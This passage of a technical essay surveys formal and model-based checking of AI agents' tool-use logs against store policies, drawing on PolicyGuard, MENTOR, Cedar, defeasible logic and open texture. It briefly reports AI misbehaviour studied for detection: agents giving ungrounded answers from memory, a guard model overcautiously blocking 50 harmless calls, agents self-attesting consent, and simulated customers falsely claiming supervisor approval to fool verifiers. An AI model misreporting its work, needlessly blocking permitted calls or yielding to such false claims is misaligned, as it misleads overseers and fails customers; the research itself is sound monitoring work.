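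The method's soundness theorem has the same limit, because it assumes a perfect labeling function, one that never assigns a false proposition and never omits a relevant true one. With such a function, if the algorithm reports a violation, no continuation of the log can satisfy the formula, and if it reports satisfaction, no continuation can violate it. Without one, the guarantee is lost, and a single labeling error can make the verdict wrong. For example, if the labeler wrongly marks *verify* as true at step 1 of log B, R1 passes.

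Six models, from Qwen 2.5 7B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, labeled 87–99% of propositions correctly in the kitchen and science lab environments, but only 77–79% in the truck environment. Lack of ability is unlikely to explain such similar truck scores from such different models. A more likely cause is missing information. The labeler's prompt contains the text of an action, but the correct labels come from the state of the environment, which includes facts such as whether an area of the truck is free.

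None of these environments has a customer, so the high scores are weak evidence that a labeler can detect consent. Accuracy can also mislead when events are rare. If a customer consents at one step in 50, a labeler that always answers "no" is 98% accurate but misses every consent.

### How small errors grow

Suppose a labeler has a 1% chance of mislabeling *agree* at each step, independently of other steps and whether the true label is "yes" or "no". If the customer never consents, a single false "yes" before the refund hides the breach, and the chance of at least one in the n steps before the refund is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. If the customer consents once in those n steps, a false alarm occurs only when the labeler misses that step and makes no false "yes" at the other n − 1, which has a probability of 0.01 × 0.99ⁿ⁻¹.

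| Steps before the refund | Missed violation, if there was no consent | False alarm, if there was consent |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 0.9% |
| 50 | 39.5% | 0.6% |
| 200 | 86.6% | 0.1% |

On long logs, this labeler would therefore make R3 nearly useless for catching breaches, though R3 would hardly ever raise a false alarm. Users might mistake the lack of alarms for good behaviour. A prohibition, such as a rule that the agent must never promise a delivery date, would instead be prone to false alarms, because one false label anywhere in the log would register as a breach. The middle column would then give the rate of false alarms on compliant logs.

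Real errors are not independent. A labeler that mistakes "okay" for consent will err repeatedly in chatty conversations and never in terse ones. Asking the model about fewer steps helps whether or not the errors are independent. Under R3, only a customer's reply to a refund proposal can be consent, and most logs have one or two such replies.

Anand and colleagues measured how the labeler affects MENTOR as a whole by changing only the labeler. The figures show how often an agent completed a task compliantly in all three runs, for agents using Qwen3 and Gemma 4 respectively. Sneaky Sasquatch is one of the domains in their own benchmark, and the retail tasks come from τ²-bench.

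| Labeler | Sneaky Sasquatch | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 / 0.79 | 0.35 / 0.31 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.70 / 0.62 | 0.39 / 0.33 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned as a labeler | 0.68 / 0.60 | 0.44 / 0.28 |
| Five open-weight models without fine-tuning | 0.02–0.07 / 0.05–0.09 | 0.35–0.44 / 0.25–0.28 |

On the Sasquatch tasks, using MENTOR with a poor labeler was worse than not using MENTOR. Without MENTOR, the two agents completed 33% and 23% of the tasks in all five runs, which is a harder test. This is possibly because the labeler's interpretation of the task determines the agent's duties, and MENTOR makes it harder for an agent to finish while a duty is open. In retail, the choice of labeler made little difference, so something else must have kept the scores down.

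The fine-tuned model could ease concerns about cost, although GPT-4.1 cost only 0.3 to 1.2 US cents per test case. It was trained on GPT-4.1's labels, so it will have picked up some of that model's mistakes. Anand and colleagues say that MENTOR does not suit settings where the agent must interact with people, which rules out R3 and R5.

### Whether the tools returned what the agent said

An explanation under R5 should at least be based on facts from the store's records. Elkoussy and Perez check this with a predicate that they also call grounding, in a different sense from the linking of phrases to tools:

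`∀e ∈ ent(a). e ∈ out(τ)`

Here `ent(a)` is the set of identifiers, file paths and numbers that a text pattern extracts from the agent's final answer, and `out(τ)` is the set of those found in tool outputs. If an agent tells a customer "you paid $85" and no tool returned 85, the answer fails. But if the agent gives the price of order 18 as the price of order 17, the answer passes, because the predicate only requires that the number appeared in some tool output.

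Elkoussy and Perez tried it on 160 questions about where a function or class is defined in 16 Python repositories. The agents could list directories and read files. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen3.5-397B answered 49.7% correctly and Gemma-4-31B 48.8%, but none of the correct answers was grounded. Elkoussy and Perez suggest that the models were answering from memory, because the share of correct answers fell from 52% to 24% as the repositories became less popular. They concede that popular repositories may also differ in size and complexity. Exact matching could also explain some of the grounding failures, since an agent that joins a directory name from one result to a file name from another produces a path that appears in neither.

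Refusals satisfy the predicate vacuously. With a stricter prompt to answer from retrieved evidence or refuse, Gemma's rate of grounded answers rose from 1.6% to 13.1%, but about three-quarters of those were not correct answers.

### Reading the whole conversation

Kang, Yu and Hwang (2026), in *POLICYGUARD*, found 43 separate requirements in the airline policy of τ²-bench. A program could decide 14 of them from the arguments of the call that changes a booking. The other 29 depend on the dialogue or on earlier tool results. Kang and colleagues use this count to show the limits of systems that examine only the pending call. A checker with the whole log can do more, because 10 of the 29 need only earlier tool results, such as whether the passenger has already flown part of the trip. They class the remaining 19 as depending on dialogue, though one of these, the ban on combining a tool call with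 a message, concerns only the form of the agent's turn.

They also calculate what a guard loses by ignoring the history. Let A be the pending call, H the history and p the probability, given both, that the call complies. If a guard sees only A and outputs a probability of compliance, its lowest possible mean squared error is

E[p(1 − p)] + E[Var(p | A)]

The first term is the error that remains even with the full history, and the second is the error added by not having it. Suppose half of all `issue_refund(17, $80)` calls come after consent. With the history, p is always 1 or 0 and the error is zero. Without it, the guard's best output is always 0.5, which gives an error of 0.25.

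PolicyGuard gives the conversation to a second language model, the verifier. Another model writes a checklist for each tool from the policy, and the verifier receives both the checklist and the original policy text. Before each call that changes a record, the verifier marks each item on that tool's checklist as met or not, then either passes the call or blocks it and tells the agent what is missing. Kang and colleagues ran each of the 50 airline tasks four times and counted the tasks in which the agent succeeded every time.

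| Agent and verifier | Without PolicyGuard | With PolicyGuard |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 58% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 72% | 78% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 48% | 60% |

With GPT-5.4, asking the agent to review its own calls against the same policy and checklist gained 4 points instead of 12. PolicyGuard's gains in retail and telecom were under one point each.

Another test withheld the dialogue from a version of the verifier that had no checklist. None of the 104 runs that required a booking change then succeeded, compared with 26% when the verifier could read the conversation. This confirms that the verifier needs the dialogue, but the result was almost guaranteed, because the policy requires the customer's confirmation before any change and the verifier can't find that confirmation without the messages. The test doesn't measure how accurately the verifier reads a confirmation when there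 is one.

PolicyGuard also uses one model both to interpret the dialogue and to apply the rules, and the model can make mistakes in either task. Anand and colleagues describe a run in which DynaGuard, another model that judges calls, blocked 50 calls in a row for lack of user confirmation, including simple lookups that did not need it. For scoring finished logs, it is safer to have the model extract confirmations from the dialogue and use a formula to determine which calls required them.

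Customers can also say things that aren't true. In tests by Kang and colleagues, simulated customers falsely claimed that a supervisor had approved a forbidden request. The verifier had instructions to trust tool results over users' claims, but the share of forbidden requests that GPT-5.4 handled correctly in all four runs still fell from 100% to 87.5%, compared with 75% for the agent alone. At the returns desk, the store can avoid this problem in R4 by having code label the supervisor's approval from the result of `request_approval` and ignore what the customer says.

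## Exceptions, overrides and conflicts between rules

R4, the only rule at the returns desk with an exception, requires a supervisor's approval for a refund above $200 unless it is for a recalled item. The encoder has to decide where to put that exception. In the encodings below, *large* means the refund is above $200, and *approved* is true from the step at which a supervisor approves the refund.

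### Three encodings of R4

The exception can be part of the condition:

`□(refund ∧ large ∧ ¬recalled → approved)`

It can also be a separate rule that defeats the general one. Here *needs* means that the refund needs approval, ⇒ marks a rule that another rule can defeat, and > means "overrides":

- d1: `large ⇒ needs`
- d2: `recalled ⇒ ¬needs`
- `d2 > d1`

These lines only determine whether the duty applies. A formula that never has to change, `□(refund ∧ needs → approved)`, then checks whether the agent fulfilled it.

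Or the encoder can number the rules and have the checker stop at the first one that matches:

1. Recalled item: no approval needed.
2. Refund above $200: approval needed.
3. Any other refund: no approval needed.

All three encodings produce the same verdict on every log, so the choice between them matters only when the policy changes. Suppose the store adds a rule that recalled items still need approval if the customer is a reseller. "Still" suggests that this rule restores the old approval requirement for large refunds and does not create one for a $50 refund, though the wording is ambiguous.

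| Encoding | Addition for resellers | Effect on the existing lines |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | `□(refund ∧ large ∧ recalled ∧ reseller → approved)` | none |
| Defeating rule | d3: `large, recalled, reseller ⇒ needs`, and `d3 > d2` | none |
| Numbered list | "Large refund, recalled item, reseller: approval needed" | the new line must go first, and the others move down |

In the numbered list, a new line at the bottom would never apply, because line 1 already catches every recalled item.

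The condition looks as easy to extend as the defeating rule only because the reseller rule is a restriction. If the store next exempts resellers who have a recall contract, the encoder has to find the reseller formula and add `¬contract` to it. With defeating rules, the encoder only adds another line, d4: `recalled, contract ⇒ ¬needs`, and the priority `d4 > d3`.

### Logics that can withdraw a conclusion

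Temporal logic, like classical logic, is monotonic, meaning that whatever follows from a set of premises still follows when more premises are added. Adding a formula to a constraint list can therefore rule out more logs, but it can't make a failing log pass.

If a procedure requires approval for large refunds but exempts recalled items, writing the exemption as a separate rule in classical logic produces a contradiction. The rules `large → needs` and `recalled → ¬needs` together imply that a large refund of $300 for a recalled item both needs approval and doesn't. Governatori (2014), in *Thou Shalt is not You Will*, encounters the same problem when translating an invented privacy law into temporal logic, and solves it by adding to the general rule the condition that the exception doesn't hold.

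Reiter (1979), in *A Logic for Default Reasoning*, proposed a logic whose conclusions later observations can overturn. A default consists of a prerequisite, a justification and a consequent. R4 becomes

`large : ¬recalled / needs`

A refund needs approval if it is known to be large and it is consistent to assume that the item is not recalled. *A Tutorial on Default Logics* (Antoniou, 1999) gives the example of a German football match that will take place unless there is snow in the stadium. A classical rule would require the organisers to establish in advance that there will be no snow, so they could never schedule a match in winter.

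If the recall field is missing from a log, the default rule still implies that the refund needs approval, whereas the classical rule implies nothing. A labeler that returns "false" for any fact it can't find already applies the default assumption, perhaps without anyone having decided this.

Two defaults can contradict each other. Antoniou imagines someone who belongs to both the Greens and a motoring association. By default, Greens dislike cars and members of the association like them. Reiter's logic then gives two extensions, which are alternative, internally consistent sets of conclusions. If d1 and d2 conflicted in this way, a $300 refund for a recalled item would need approval in one extension but not in the other, and the checker would have to choose between them.

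Defeasible logic, which Donald Nute introduced and Governatori and others developed, is more cautious. If two applicable rules contradict each other and neither overrides the other, it draws neither conclusion. As Antoniou, Billington and colleagues, in *Representation Results for Defeasible Logic*, define it, a statement q is defeasibly provable if facts and strict rules prove it, or if three conditions hold:

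1. some rule for q applies;
2. facts and strict rules do not prove ¬q;
3. every rule for ¬q either does not apply or loses to a stronger rule for q that does apply.

One example is a $300 refund to a reseller for a recalled item, with rules d1 to d3. In the derivation, +Δ marks what is provable from facts and strict rules, −Δ marks what has been shown to be unprovable from them, and +∂ marks what is defeasibly provable.

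| Line | Conclusion | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +Δ large | fact |
| 2 | +Δ recalled | fact |
| 3 | +Δ reseller | fact |
| 4 | +∂ large | line 1 |
| 5 | +∂ recalled | line 2 |
| 6 | +∂ reseller | line 3 |
| 7 | −Δ ¬needs | it is not a fact, and no strict rule concludes it |
| 8 | +∂ needs | d3 applies (lines 4–6), ¬needs has no strict proof (line 7), and d3 overrides d2, the only rule for ¬needs |

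For a customer who is not a reseller, d3 doesn't apply and d2 defeats d1, so ¬needs follows. Adding the fact that the customer is a reseller removes that conclusion, which is impossible in a monotonic logic.

Computing time is not an obstacle to using defeasible logic. *Propositional Defeasible Logic has Linear Complexity* shows that it grows only linearly with the size of the rule set, and Antoniou and colleagues mention a program that can handle hundreds of thousands of rules. They also prove that every defeasible theory has an equivalent without priorities, so priorities don't let an encoder express anything new, though they do make a policy easier to maintain.

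Exceptions can also have unintended effects. Rule d2 opposes every rule that concludes *needs*, not just d1. Suppose the store starts requiring approval for refunds to accounts opened that day, and the encoder adds this rule without a priority. If the item is recalled, d2 cancels the new duty as well, though nobody decided that it should. Giving each duty its own conclusion, such as `needs_R4`, prevents this.

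Several recent systems use defeasible rules for agents or for the texts that govern them. *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning* (2026) encodes laws for robots in defeasible deontic logic, which adds operators for what is obligatory, permitted and forbidden. *Toward Robust Legal Text Formalization into Defeasible Deontic Logic using LLMs* (2025) uses language models to translate legal texts into the same logic. In *LOGicalThought* (2025), a model labels the rules it extracts and declares which override which. *PolicyKG* (Kaewsawee et al., 2026) records overrides in institutional policies as annotations, but leaves reasoning with them to a later program.

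### Duties that begin with a breach

An agent that pays $300 without approval may be following an exception or breaching a rule. *An Update Semantics for Defeasible Obligations* (2013) distinguishes duties that a stronger rule overrides from duties that someone violates. The agent has no duty to get approval if the item is recalled, but if it merely forgot to ask, it has violated a duty that still holds.

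Suppose the store adds R6: if you issue a refund without the approval R4 requires, report it to a supervisor. Each of these logs contains a $300 refund for an ordinary item.

| Log | Approval | Report | "R4 and R6" | "Approval or report" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| K | yes | no | pass | pass |
| L | no | yes | fail | pass |
| M | no | no | fail | fail |

A single pass-or-fail formula has to group log L with either K or M. If the formula requires both rules, the agent gains nothing by reporting the refund. If the formula accepts a report in place of approval, it treats a breach as an exception, and the agent can skip every approval as long as it reports the refund afterwards.

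Rules such as R6 are called contrary-to-duty obligations, and in 1963 the philosopher Roderick Chisholm showed how hard they are to formalise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontic Logic* gives his four sentences: (1) Jones ought to go and help his neighbours; (2) it ought to be that if he goes, he tells them he is coming; (3) if he doesn't go, he ought not to tell them he is coming; and (4) he doesn't go.

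A version of this puzzle arises at the returns desk. O means "it ought to be that", *a* means that the agent gets approval, and *r* means that it files a report.

| Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|
| The agent ought to get approval. | `O a` |
| It ought to be that if the agent gets approval, it files no report. | `O(a → ¬r)` |
| If the agent doesn't get approval, it ought to file a report. | `¬a → O r` |
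| The agent doesn't get approval. | `¬a` |

In standard deontic logic, the top two formulas give `O ¬r` and the bottom two give `O r`, so the agent both ought and ought not to file a report, even though the sentences seem consistent and none seems to follow from the others. Rewriting the duty to report as `O(¬a → r)` removes the contradiction, but that formula follows from `O a` alone, as does `O(¬a → ¬r)`, a duty not to file a report when approval is missing.

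One common reply is to give conditional duty its own operator, written `O(r | ¬a)`. In an early version, this formula is true if the best situations without approval all include a report. A situation with approval can be better still, so the logs can be ranked with K above L and L above M. *Modeling Deontic Modal Logic in ASP* (2025) avoids the contradiction by treating norms as constraints that other rules can pre-empt.

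The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contrary-to-Duty Paradox* describes Carmo and Jones's solution, which distinguishes ideal from actual obligations. Ideally the agent gets approval and files no report, but once it has decided not to ask, its actual duty is to report. The article objects that "ought" does not seem to have two meanings here, and that the duties hold at different times. The difference in timing fits R6, because the duty to report starts when the refund goes out. It is a less convincing explanation in the example of Jones and his neighbours, because Jones would have to tell them before he arrived.

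Researchers on compliance checking have argued about whether temporal logic can represent such rules. Governatori's example is a privacy law that forbids collecting personal information without a court order, but accepts destroying the information unread as a defence. The law also forbids collecting medical information unless the collector is permitted to collect personal information. In the example, an organisation with no court order collects both kinds and then destroys the personal information. About a dozen legal professionals agreed that collecting the medical information was illegal, because a defence for collecting personal information is not permission to collect it. Governatori's temporal logic encoding nevertheless classified the organisation's actions as compliant.

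Alechina, Dastani and Logan (2016), in *Expressibility of Norms in Temporal Logic*, blame the encoding, which translated "permitted" as "will eventually happen". They write a separate formula for each grade of compliance instead. The same method works for R4 and R6, with *b* for a refund that lacks the approval it needs:

| Verdict | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Compliant | `□¬b` | log K |
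| Repaired | `◇b ∧ □(b → ◇report)` | log L |
| Unrepaired | `◇(b ∧ ¬◇report)` | log M |

Every log satisfies exactly one of the three. Governatori anticipated this kind of answer and objected that people must first work out which runs break the rules, so the logic adds little. That work is trivial for two rules but not for a long policy with many exceptions, which is a good reason to derive the duties with defeasible rules and use temporal formulas only to check whether a run meets them.

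The formula for repaired breaches also lets one report cover several breaches. If the agent makes two unapproved refunds and then files a single report, both count as repaired. Adding the order number to the formula helps unless both refunds are on the same order. *Linking sanctions to norms in practice* (2022) labels each violation with the time it occurred, and extends temporal logic with conditions for deadlines, repairs and punishments.

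### When the policy doesn't rank its rules

Suppose one line of the policy allows the agent to refund recalled items without approval, and another forbids it from refunding resellers without approval. A reseller then returns a recalled item. If the policy doesn't specify which line takes precedence, the result depends on the language used to encode the policy.

| Encoding | Result |
|---|---|
| Cedar | forbids the refund |
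| Catala | stops with an error |
| Default logic | one extension allows the refund and another forbids it |
| Defeasible logic | draws neither conclusion |
| Numbered list | follows whichever line comes first |

Cedar is Amazon's language for deciding whether to authorise a request, and AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies* explains how to apply it to an agent's tools. Cedar allows a call only if at least one `permit` policy matches it and no `forbid` policy does. The order of the policies doesn't matter, which the AWS Security Blog says Cedar's developers have proved. An `unless` clause on a `forbid` policy limits where that policy applies but doesn't grant permission. As with temporal formulas, an encoder can add a restriction as a new line, but to create an exemption they must edit every `forbid` that would block it. AWS's example policy for a refund tool contains a small translation error.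 The stated limit is "$500 or less", but the code requires an amount below 500, so it would refuse a refund of exactly $500.

Cedar has no memory of earlier calls, so to apply R4, the software that submits the request has to include the supervisor's approval in it. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (Mondl, Maisel and Brock, 2026) uses a language model to write Cedar policies and leaves the order of actions to future work.

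Catala is a programming language developed by researchers in France for turning legislation into code. Laws often state a general rule in one article and its exceptions in others. Catala lets the encoder keep that structure by attaching each exception to the rule it modifies. In Catala, R4 would have a general rule, an exception for recalled items and an exception to that exception for resellers. If two exceptions of equal rank apply and give different answers, the program reports the conflict instead of choosing between them.

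The most direct solution is to rank the rules explicitly. AOPL, a 2008 policy language for agents, has strict statements, defeasible statements and priorities between the defeasible ones. *Autonomous Agents and Policy Compliance* (2025) builds on it. These priorities work for conflicts that somebody foresaw. A blanket ranking, such as "safety rules come before service rules", also covers unforeseen conflicts, but only between categories. It wouldn't resolve a conflict between two rules about refunds.

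Letting the prohibition win makes sense when a system blocks calls, because a wrong refusal usually causes only a delay. In scoring, it penalizes the agent for a contradiction in the store's own policy. Catala's approach is better suited to finished logs. The checker should mark the rule as unresolved and refer the conflict to whoever owns the policy. *AUTOCEDAR* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) does this while the policy is still being written. If one sentence allows a request that another denies, it sends the conflict to a reviewer instead of relying on Cedar to settle it.

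### Finding rules that no trajectory can satisfy

An SMT solver can find some conflicts before there are any logs. Suppose the store adds R7, which tells the agent to quote the refund's transaction number when it asks for approval. This seems harmless, but `issue_refund` creates that number. Leaving recalls aside, let *x* be the amount of a refund, *r* the step at which the agent issues it and *s* the step at which the supervisor approves it:

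- R4: `x > 200 → s < r`
- R7: `x > 200 → r < s`

If an encoder checks only whether both rules can hold together, the solver will find a solution, possibly an $80 refund, that satisfies them vacuously because neither rule applies to it. The encoder has to add the condition `x > 200` so that both rules apply. R4 then requires s < r and R7 requires r < s, which is a contradiction, so the solver finds no solution. Since *r* and *s* can be any whole numbers, this result holds for logs of every length.

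An agent could still satisfy both rules by never refunding more than $200. But if the policy also requires it to pay every valid claim, no trajectory with a valid $300 claim can comply.

In a long policy, the encoder also needs to know which rules cause a contradiction. Vatsa and colleagues delete conditions one at a time until removing any more would end the contradiction. Applied to R1, R2, R3, R4 and R7, this method discards R1 to R3, because the contradiction remains without them, and keeps R4 and R7. AutoCedar would miss this conflict because it checks single requests, and R4 and R7 conflict only about order.

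AOPL's definition of consistency has the same gap. A policy is consistent if, in every state of the agent's world, its rules lead to a coherent set of conclusions. Before the refund, R4 forbids paying and R7 forbids asking for approval. These conclusions are coherent, but the agent can do neither. Other builders leave the search for conflicts to people. In *interwhen* (Bhat, Ekbote and colleagues, 2026), a model writes checkers with machine-checked proofs, but a person still has to make sure that the specification contains no conflicting rules.

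### Waivers from a supervisor

People override rules too. Suppose the approval tool fails one evening, and a supervisor phones to say the agent may make refunds of up to $400 without asking. The log of a $300 refund that evening looks just like log M, so the store has to record the waiver somewhere the checker can read it.

A usable waiver record lists the supervisor, the rule, the orders or amounts covered, and the start and end times. The encoder can then treat the waiver as another defeating rule, `waived ⇒ ¬needs`, with priority over d1 and d3. The checker should accept the waiver only if the supervisor had the authority to grant it and did so before the refund. Forgiveness after the refund excuses a breach, as destroying the data does in Governatori's example, but does not show that the agent had permission when it acted.

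An agent's claim that a supervisor agreed should count no more than a customer's. If there is no record of a waiver, the checker can report a breach based on the log, and the store can add the missing waiver and rerun the check. The store should keep both results. If supervisors waive R4 for half of all large refunds, the $200 limit is probably too low.

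## Rules that resist formal encoding

R5 is the only rule at the returns desk without a complete encoding. The formula `□(refuse → ◇explain)` covers its first half but omits the duty to "offer a reasonable alternative". Many company policies contain similar rules. Bhat and colleagues give "respond as soon as possible" and "prioritize customer satisfaction" as examples that are hard to check. An encoder can nearly always write some formula for such a rule, but problems arise when the formula scores a log incorrectly.

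| Obstacle | Rule | Simple encoding | Case it gets wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vague term | Offer a reasonable alternative. | After a refusal, the agent offers a repair, an exchange or a voucher. | A $1 voucher for a broken $900 fridge passes. |
| Discretion | Use judgment when a return is a few days late. | Refund only if the return is at most three days late. | A refund on day four to a customer who was in hospital fails. |
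| Quality of speech | Explain refusals clearly. | The message contains "because" and has at most 60 words. | "Refused because of 4(b)(ii)" passes. |
| Purpose | Do not help a customer evade the $200 limit. | Refunds on one order that total more than $200 need approval. | A $200 refund plus a $100 "goodwill" voucher passes. |
| Unlogged conduct | Consider the customer's history before refusing. | The agent opens the history before refusing. | An agent that opens the history and ignores it passes. |
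| Common knowledge | Pay refunds to the original card. | The refund's card number matches the order's. | A refund to a card that the customer has just reported stolen passes. |
| Comparison across cases | Treat like customers alike. | Each log satisfies R1 to R5. | Two customers with the same history get different answers, and both logs pass. |

### Why the encodings fail

These failures have different causes, and a remedy for one cause does nothing for another.

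Sometimes people agree on the verdict and the records contain every relevant fact, but no formula in the formal language separates the logs that follow the rule from those that break it. This is true of "treat like customers alike" if the checker reads one log at a time, and of the `toggle_hold` rule in LTLf. A richer language or ordinary code solves the problem. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025), which translates policies into a compact rule language, lists temporal and probabilistic constraints among those the language might not capture.

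In other cases the log lacks the evidence. An agent that opens a customer's history and ignores it can leave the same log as one that considers it, and Huang's result implies that no formal language can then tell the two apart. The store has to record more or change the rule. *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications* (2026) ran 36 rules on each of 11 applications, and its "missing information" verdicts came mainly from rules that refer to documents the checker couldn't open. Access to those documents would probably settle most of these checks.

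New evidence must also come from a source other than the agent's account. *Not Self-Decidable* (Rhodes, 2026) describes a rule that forbids an agent to set the field `customer_consent_logged` to true without explicit consent. The agent fills in this field itself, so checking it shows only what the agent claimed. A `history_considered` field would have the same problem. The store could instead require the agent to name an earlier order that supports its refusal, and a program could look up that order. This rule is narrower than "consider", since an agent could decide first and look for a supporting order afterwards.

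People may disagree about whether an offer was reasonable under R5, even though the log contains the agent's full offer and a formula can require one. *Comprehensibility of Contraindications in German, UK and US Summaries of Product Characteristics* counts a term as clear if an overwhelming majority of prescribers would reach the same conclusion about the same patient. "Impaired renal function" fails this test because it has no cut-off. A store could similarly show several managers the same complete logs and see whether they agree on which offers were reasonable. If they don't, someone with authority over the policy has to decide what it means.

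*DRIP-R* (2026) finds several sources of such disagreement in retail return policies: vague terms, missing information that is needed to apply a clause, "and" or "or" that can group items in more than one way, and clauses whose meaning depends on context. A single unclear clause can change a score considerably. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) found that 66.3% of the record-changing calls by an unguarded airline agent broke the encoded rules, compared with 36.8% under a more permissive reading of the clause on confirmation.

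Several rules in the table have more than one fault. A formula over pairs of logs can compare two customers, but someone still has to decide which differences between them matter. The log may contain evidence of purpose, such as a customer asking for a split payment "so nobody has to sign it off", but often it shows only the payments. A rule that grants discretion may be clear in meaning, but it permits either choice, so it is a mistake to score one of them as a breach. An encoder can check the outer limits, such as no refunds after 60 days, and leave the choice within them unscored.

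The rule for the stolen card is missing because nobody thought to write it. None of these diagnoses fits the case well, since everyone agrees that the refund should go elsewhere, the log contains the customer's report, and a formula could forbid the payment.

Such an omission can be hard to tell from a deliberate choice. An airline policy in τ-bench lets the agent offer $50 per passenger if a customer complains about a delay and wants to change or cancel the booking. *PolicyBank* (2026) treats the requirement to change or cancel as a mistake, since a delay is just as inconvenient for passengers who keep their booking. That is plausible, but an airline might have included the condition to limit its costs. An encoder can add a missing line whenever someone notices one, but an argument from the philosophy of language implies that there will always be more lines to add.

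### The argument from open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann introduced the term "open texture" in a 1945 paper called "Verifiability". One of Waismann's examples is an animal that looks and behaves like a cat but then grows to a gigantic size. The ordinary use of "cat" doesn't settle whether it still is one. H. L. A. Hart applied the idea to legal rules in *The Concept of Law* (1961). Applied to encodings, the argument has four premises and a conclusion:

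1. The established use of most terms leaves some possible cases undecided. *Open Texture and Analyticity* quotes Waismann's statement that most empirical concepts "are not delimited in all possible directions".
2. Nobody can foresee every situation in which the question will arise.
3. A definition written in advance therefore cannot settle every case.
4. An encoder fixes the conditions of a rule in advance, and the checker then applies them to every log.
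5. On some logs, therefore, the verdict comes from the encoder's choice of conditions and not from the meaning of the policy.

The step from the second premise to the third follows Waismann closely. According to *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023), Waismann held that verification is incomplete because definitions are incomplete, and that definitions are incomplete because descriptions of the world are. Hart added that lawmakers' aims are also unsettled. People who ban vehicles from a park want quiet, but until someone brings an electric toy car, they haven't decided whether a little quiet matters more than a child's fun. When such a case arises, someone has to make a new decision.

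The argument is persuasive, but it applies to R2 as well as to R5. R2 limits a refund to what the customer "paid", and a customer may have paid partly in loyalty points. Waismann, as quoted in Zeifert's *Rethinking Hart*, attributes open texture to "most, though not … all, empirical concepts". In R2, that includes "paid" but not the comparison of two numbers. R2 still works well as code on ordinary logs, so open texture can't fully explain why R5 is hard to encode. The word "reasonable" in R5 is also vague in everyday cases. *The "open texture" of language, vagueness, and context principle* makes the same distinction, arguing that more accurate rules can remedy vagueness but not open texture.

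Premise 3 is also weaker than it looks. *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture* objects that Waismann seems to think only definitions can draw boundaries. If shared practice draws them too, a case that no definition settles may still have a right answer. The stolen card case supports this objection, because a sensible clerk handles it correctly without a definition. The encoder's problem is then that nobody has written the answer down, and examples may convey it better than a longer formula.

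### Three replies, tried on R5

A checker could decide the clear cases under R5 and mark the others as unresolved. An agent that refuses a refund and ends the conversation has offered nothing, which breaches the rule on any reading. An agent that offers free repair of a faulty kettle complies. This approach is sensible for many rules, but it may leave much of R5 undecided. A capable agent will seldom refuse without offering something, so most disputes will concern offers such as a 20% voucher for a kettle that failed after 14 months. The checker also has to recognise which cases are clear. That is easy when the agent offers nothing and much harder when it offers something.

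**The store can rewrite the policy**, for example by replacing "a reasonable alternative" with "a repair, an exchange or a voucher for at least half the price". Clearer wording seems to help people follow a rule. *Developing clinical practice guidelines* cites a study in which Dutch general practitioners followed 67% of clear recommendations and 35% of vague ones. The clear recommendations may have been easier to follow for reasons other than their wording, but an experiment with written cases of back pain also found that specific guidelines led to better decisions about tests.

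However, the rewritten line is a different rule. Under the new rule, an agent passes if it offers to exchange a discontinued model but fails if it offers a free replacement on loan while a part is on order.

A new wording can increase agreement and still be wrong. Rhodes had four language models sort 231 conditions from regulatory texts into those that a fixed procedure can check and those that need judgment. Instructions with a decision procedure and worked examples led the models to agree on 71 conditions they had previously disputed, but the agreed answer was correct for only 57.7% of them. Answering "a fixed procedure can check it" every time would have been correct for 74.6% of them. This is only an analogy for R5, because the models were classifying conditions, not applying a policy. The answers treated as correct also came from another language model.

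Rewriting a vague rule as a precise one makes the most sense for situations that recur. The legal scholar Louis Kaplow argued in 1992 that precise rules cost more to write than open standards but less to apply, so they are worth writing when the same kind of case comes up often. For example, a store that refuses hundreds of kettle refunds a year has good reason to write a specific rule for them.

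The store can also change the tools. *Policy Loopholes in Agent Evaluation* (2026) found two real ambiguities in a retail policy, but agents could not exploit them in any of the 114 tasks. Modifying an order takes it out of "pending" status, and the tools then reject any further changes. At the returns desk, a tool that offers only alternatives the store has approved would prevent the $1 voucher and log every offer as structured data.

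**A judge can decide one vague term inside a formal rule.** R5 then becomes

`□(refuse → (◇explain ∧ ◇(offer ∧ reasonable)))`

A person or model decides whether an offer is *reasonable*, and the formula checks the rest of the rule. Alamdari and colleagues cite an agent that must "warmly greet" the customer and give its identification number before saying anything else. A labeler decides whether the greeting is warm, and the formula checks the order. Rhodes describes a similar split in a duty to disclose material conflicts of interest within three business days. Deciding whether a conflict is material requires judgment, while checking the deadline only requires counting the business days between two dates.

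This reply suits R5 best. The judge needs to see only the item, the complaint and the offer, and a manager can easily review a question that short. But the judge still has to decide whether a 20% voucher is enough, and the policy doesn't define "enough". A judge that gives consistent answers may just be applying its own standard. Rhodes had a model extract the facts for each check five times, and the answers were at least as stable for conditions that need judgment as for those that don't, though the comparison covered only 20 conditions. The store should therefore supply examples of offers that its managers have accepted and rejected, and send unfamiliar cases to the managers.

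### How much of a policy a program can check

The largest count comes from software development. Dang, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?*, built a benchmark called SWE-CC from the contribution guidelines of 12 open-source projects. A language model extracted 1,759 separate rules and filtered them using written criteria. To keep a rule, it had to name the file or record that a checker would open and write down what failure would look like. If that description needed a word such as "reasonably", "usually" or "appropriate", the rule failed the test. The filter removed 770 rules for one of four reasons:

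- the test set-up never produces the evidence, such as a discussion with a reviewer;
- the guidelines don't state what counts as passing;
- another rule already covers the same check;
- the rule depends on an outside fact, such as whether the contributor is new to the project.

Dang and colleagues don't give separate totals for these reasons. When several reasons applied to a rule, the model labelled it with whichever came first in an order that began with missing evidence, and noted the others. A vague rule about a reviewer discussion would therefore be labelled unobservable.

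The filter classed 166 of the remaining 989 rules as recommendations, so they had no checker. A rule counted as a recommendation if it expressed a preference, permitted exceptions, let the contributor judge whether it applied, or described how to do something rather than what to do. This step therefore removed much of the guidelines' advice on quality and much of the discretion they gave contributors.

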